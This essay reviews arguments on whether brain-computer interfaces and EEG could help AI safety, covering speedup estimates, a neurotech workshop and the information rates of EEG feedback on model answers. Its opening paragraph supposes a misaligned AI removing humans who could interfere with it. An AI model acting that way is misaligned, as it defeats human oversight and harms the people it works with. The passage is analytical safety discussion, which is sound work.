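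niplav's own case against BCIs starts from an AI that pursues goals its users don't share. Such an AI would have a reason to remove any human who could interfere, including one connected to it. The human would also become the slow part of the pair once the AI was more capable, so companies that left people out would have an advantage. A merger would thus be safe only with an AI that already had the right goals, and in that case it would solve a problem that no longer existed.

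Faster researchers could still help before then by working out how to make AI safe. But the people who make AI more capable would buy the same implants. niplav therefore expects no net benefit unless safety researchers get the implants first or the implants improve judgement as well as speed.

The effect would probably also be small. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that human researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power. Under another group's model, they would have to work about eight times as fast. Both estimates are for faster work of every kind, including thinking and deciding, so an implant that only replaced the keyboard would fall far short of a fivefold speedup.

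The arguments for brain interfaces rely more on what they could reveal than on how fast they could send messages. A person might follow an AI's reasoning in real time and notice a suspicious step. Neuroscientists could learn more about how brains represent values, or eventually copy a brain in software. After collecting the arguments, niplav raised their estimate of the value of such research by a factor of about 1.5, but still thought other approaches, such as studying the inner workings of AI models, were more promising.

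Other researchers have taken the idea seriously enough to compare options. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a two-hour workshop that opened with a talk by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple. Participants then ranked possible uses of neurotechnology by impact, feasibility, cost and whether they could arrive in time.

Timing may be the biggest practical obstacle. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *biological superintelligence a solution to ai safety* says the consensus is that good BCIs are unlikely before AI reaches human level, but offers no evidence. Stronger reasons for doubt are that the best published speech implant is still far slower than ordinary speech, and that surgeons would have to be willing to operate on healthy people before it could help anyone supervise AI.

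### What EEG could add

EEG is a poor way to send instructions for someone who can type or speak. Flicker spellers also occupy the eyes, while dictation and touch typing leave them free to read the AI's output. An eye tracker could do the same job as a flicker speller, so EEG has little to add even for people whose hands are busy.

EEG might be more useful for picking up reactions that people don't bother to express. Companies train AI models partly by showing people two answers and asking which is better. If each answer has 300 words, reading both takes one to two minutes, and the choice conveys at most one bit. The person therefore provides about 0.01 bits/s, and clicking faster would not change that. Recording their reaction to every sentence could provide more information in the same reading time.

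When people notice a mistake, their EEG changes within about half a second. Suppose software could detect this response with 80% accuracy, whether or not there was a mistake. The two answers contain about 40 sentences. If the reader objected to half of them, each reaction would convey 0.28 bits, and all 40 would convey 11 bits instead of one. If the reader objected to only one sentence in 20, which seems more realistic for a good model, the total would be about 2 bits. Clicking on the bad sentences would convey more information.

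niplav considers a stronger version, in which an AI shows a person possible outcomes, reads from the brain how desirable each one is, and works towards the best. It would require a signal for what the person values. EEG might pick up surprise, and readers can be surprised by a typo, an unwelcome truth or an excellent idea. niplav also doubts that the brain keeps its final goals separate from the means of reaching them.

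EEG could also warn reviewers about a passage that bothered them but that they passed over, though under the same assumptions most of its warnings would be false. A reviewer who objects to one sentence in 20 would object to ten out of 200. Software with 80% accuracy would flag eight of those ten, along with 38 of the 190 they had no objection to. The reviewer would have to wear an EEG cap while reading, then reread 46 sentences to find the eight.
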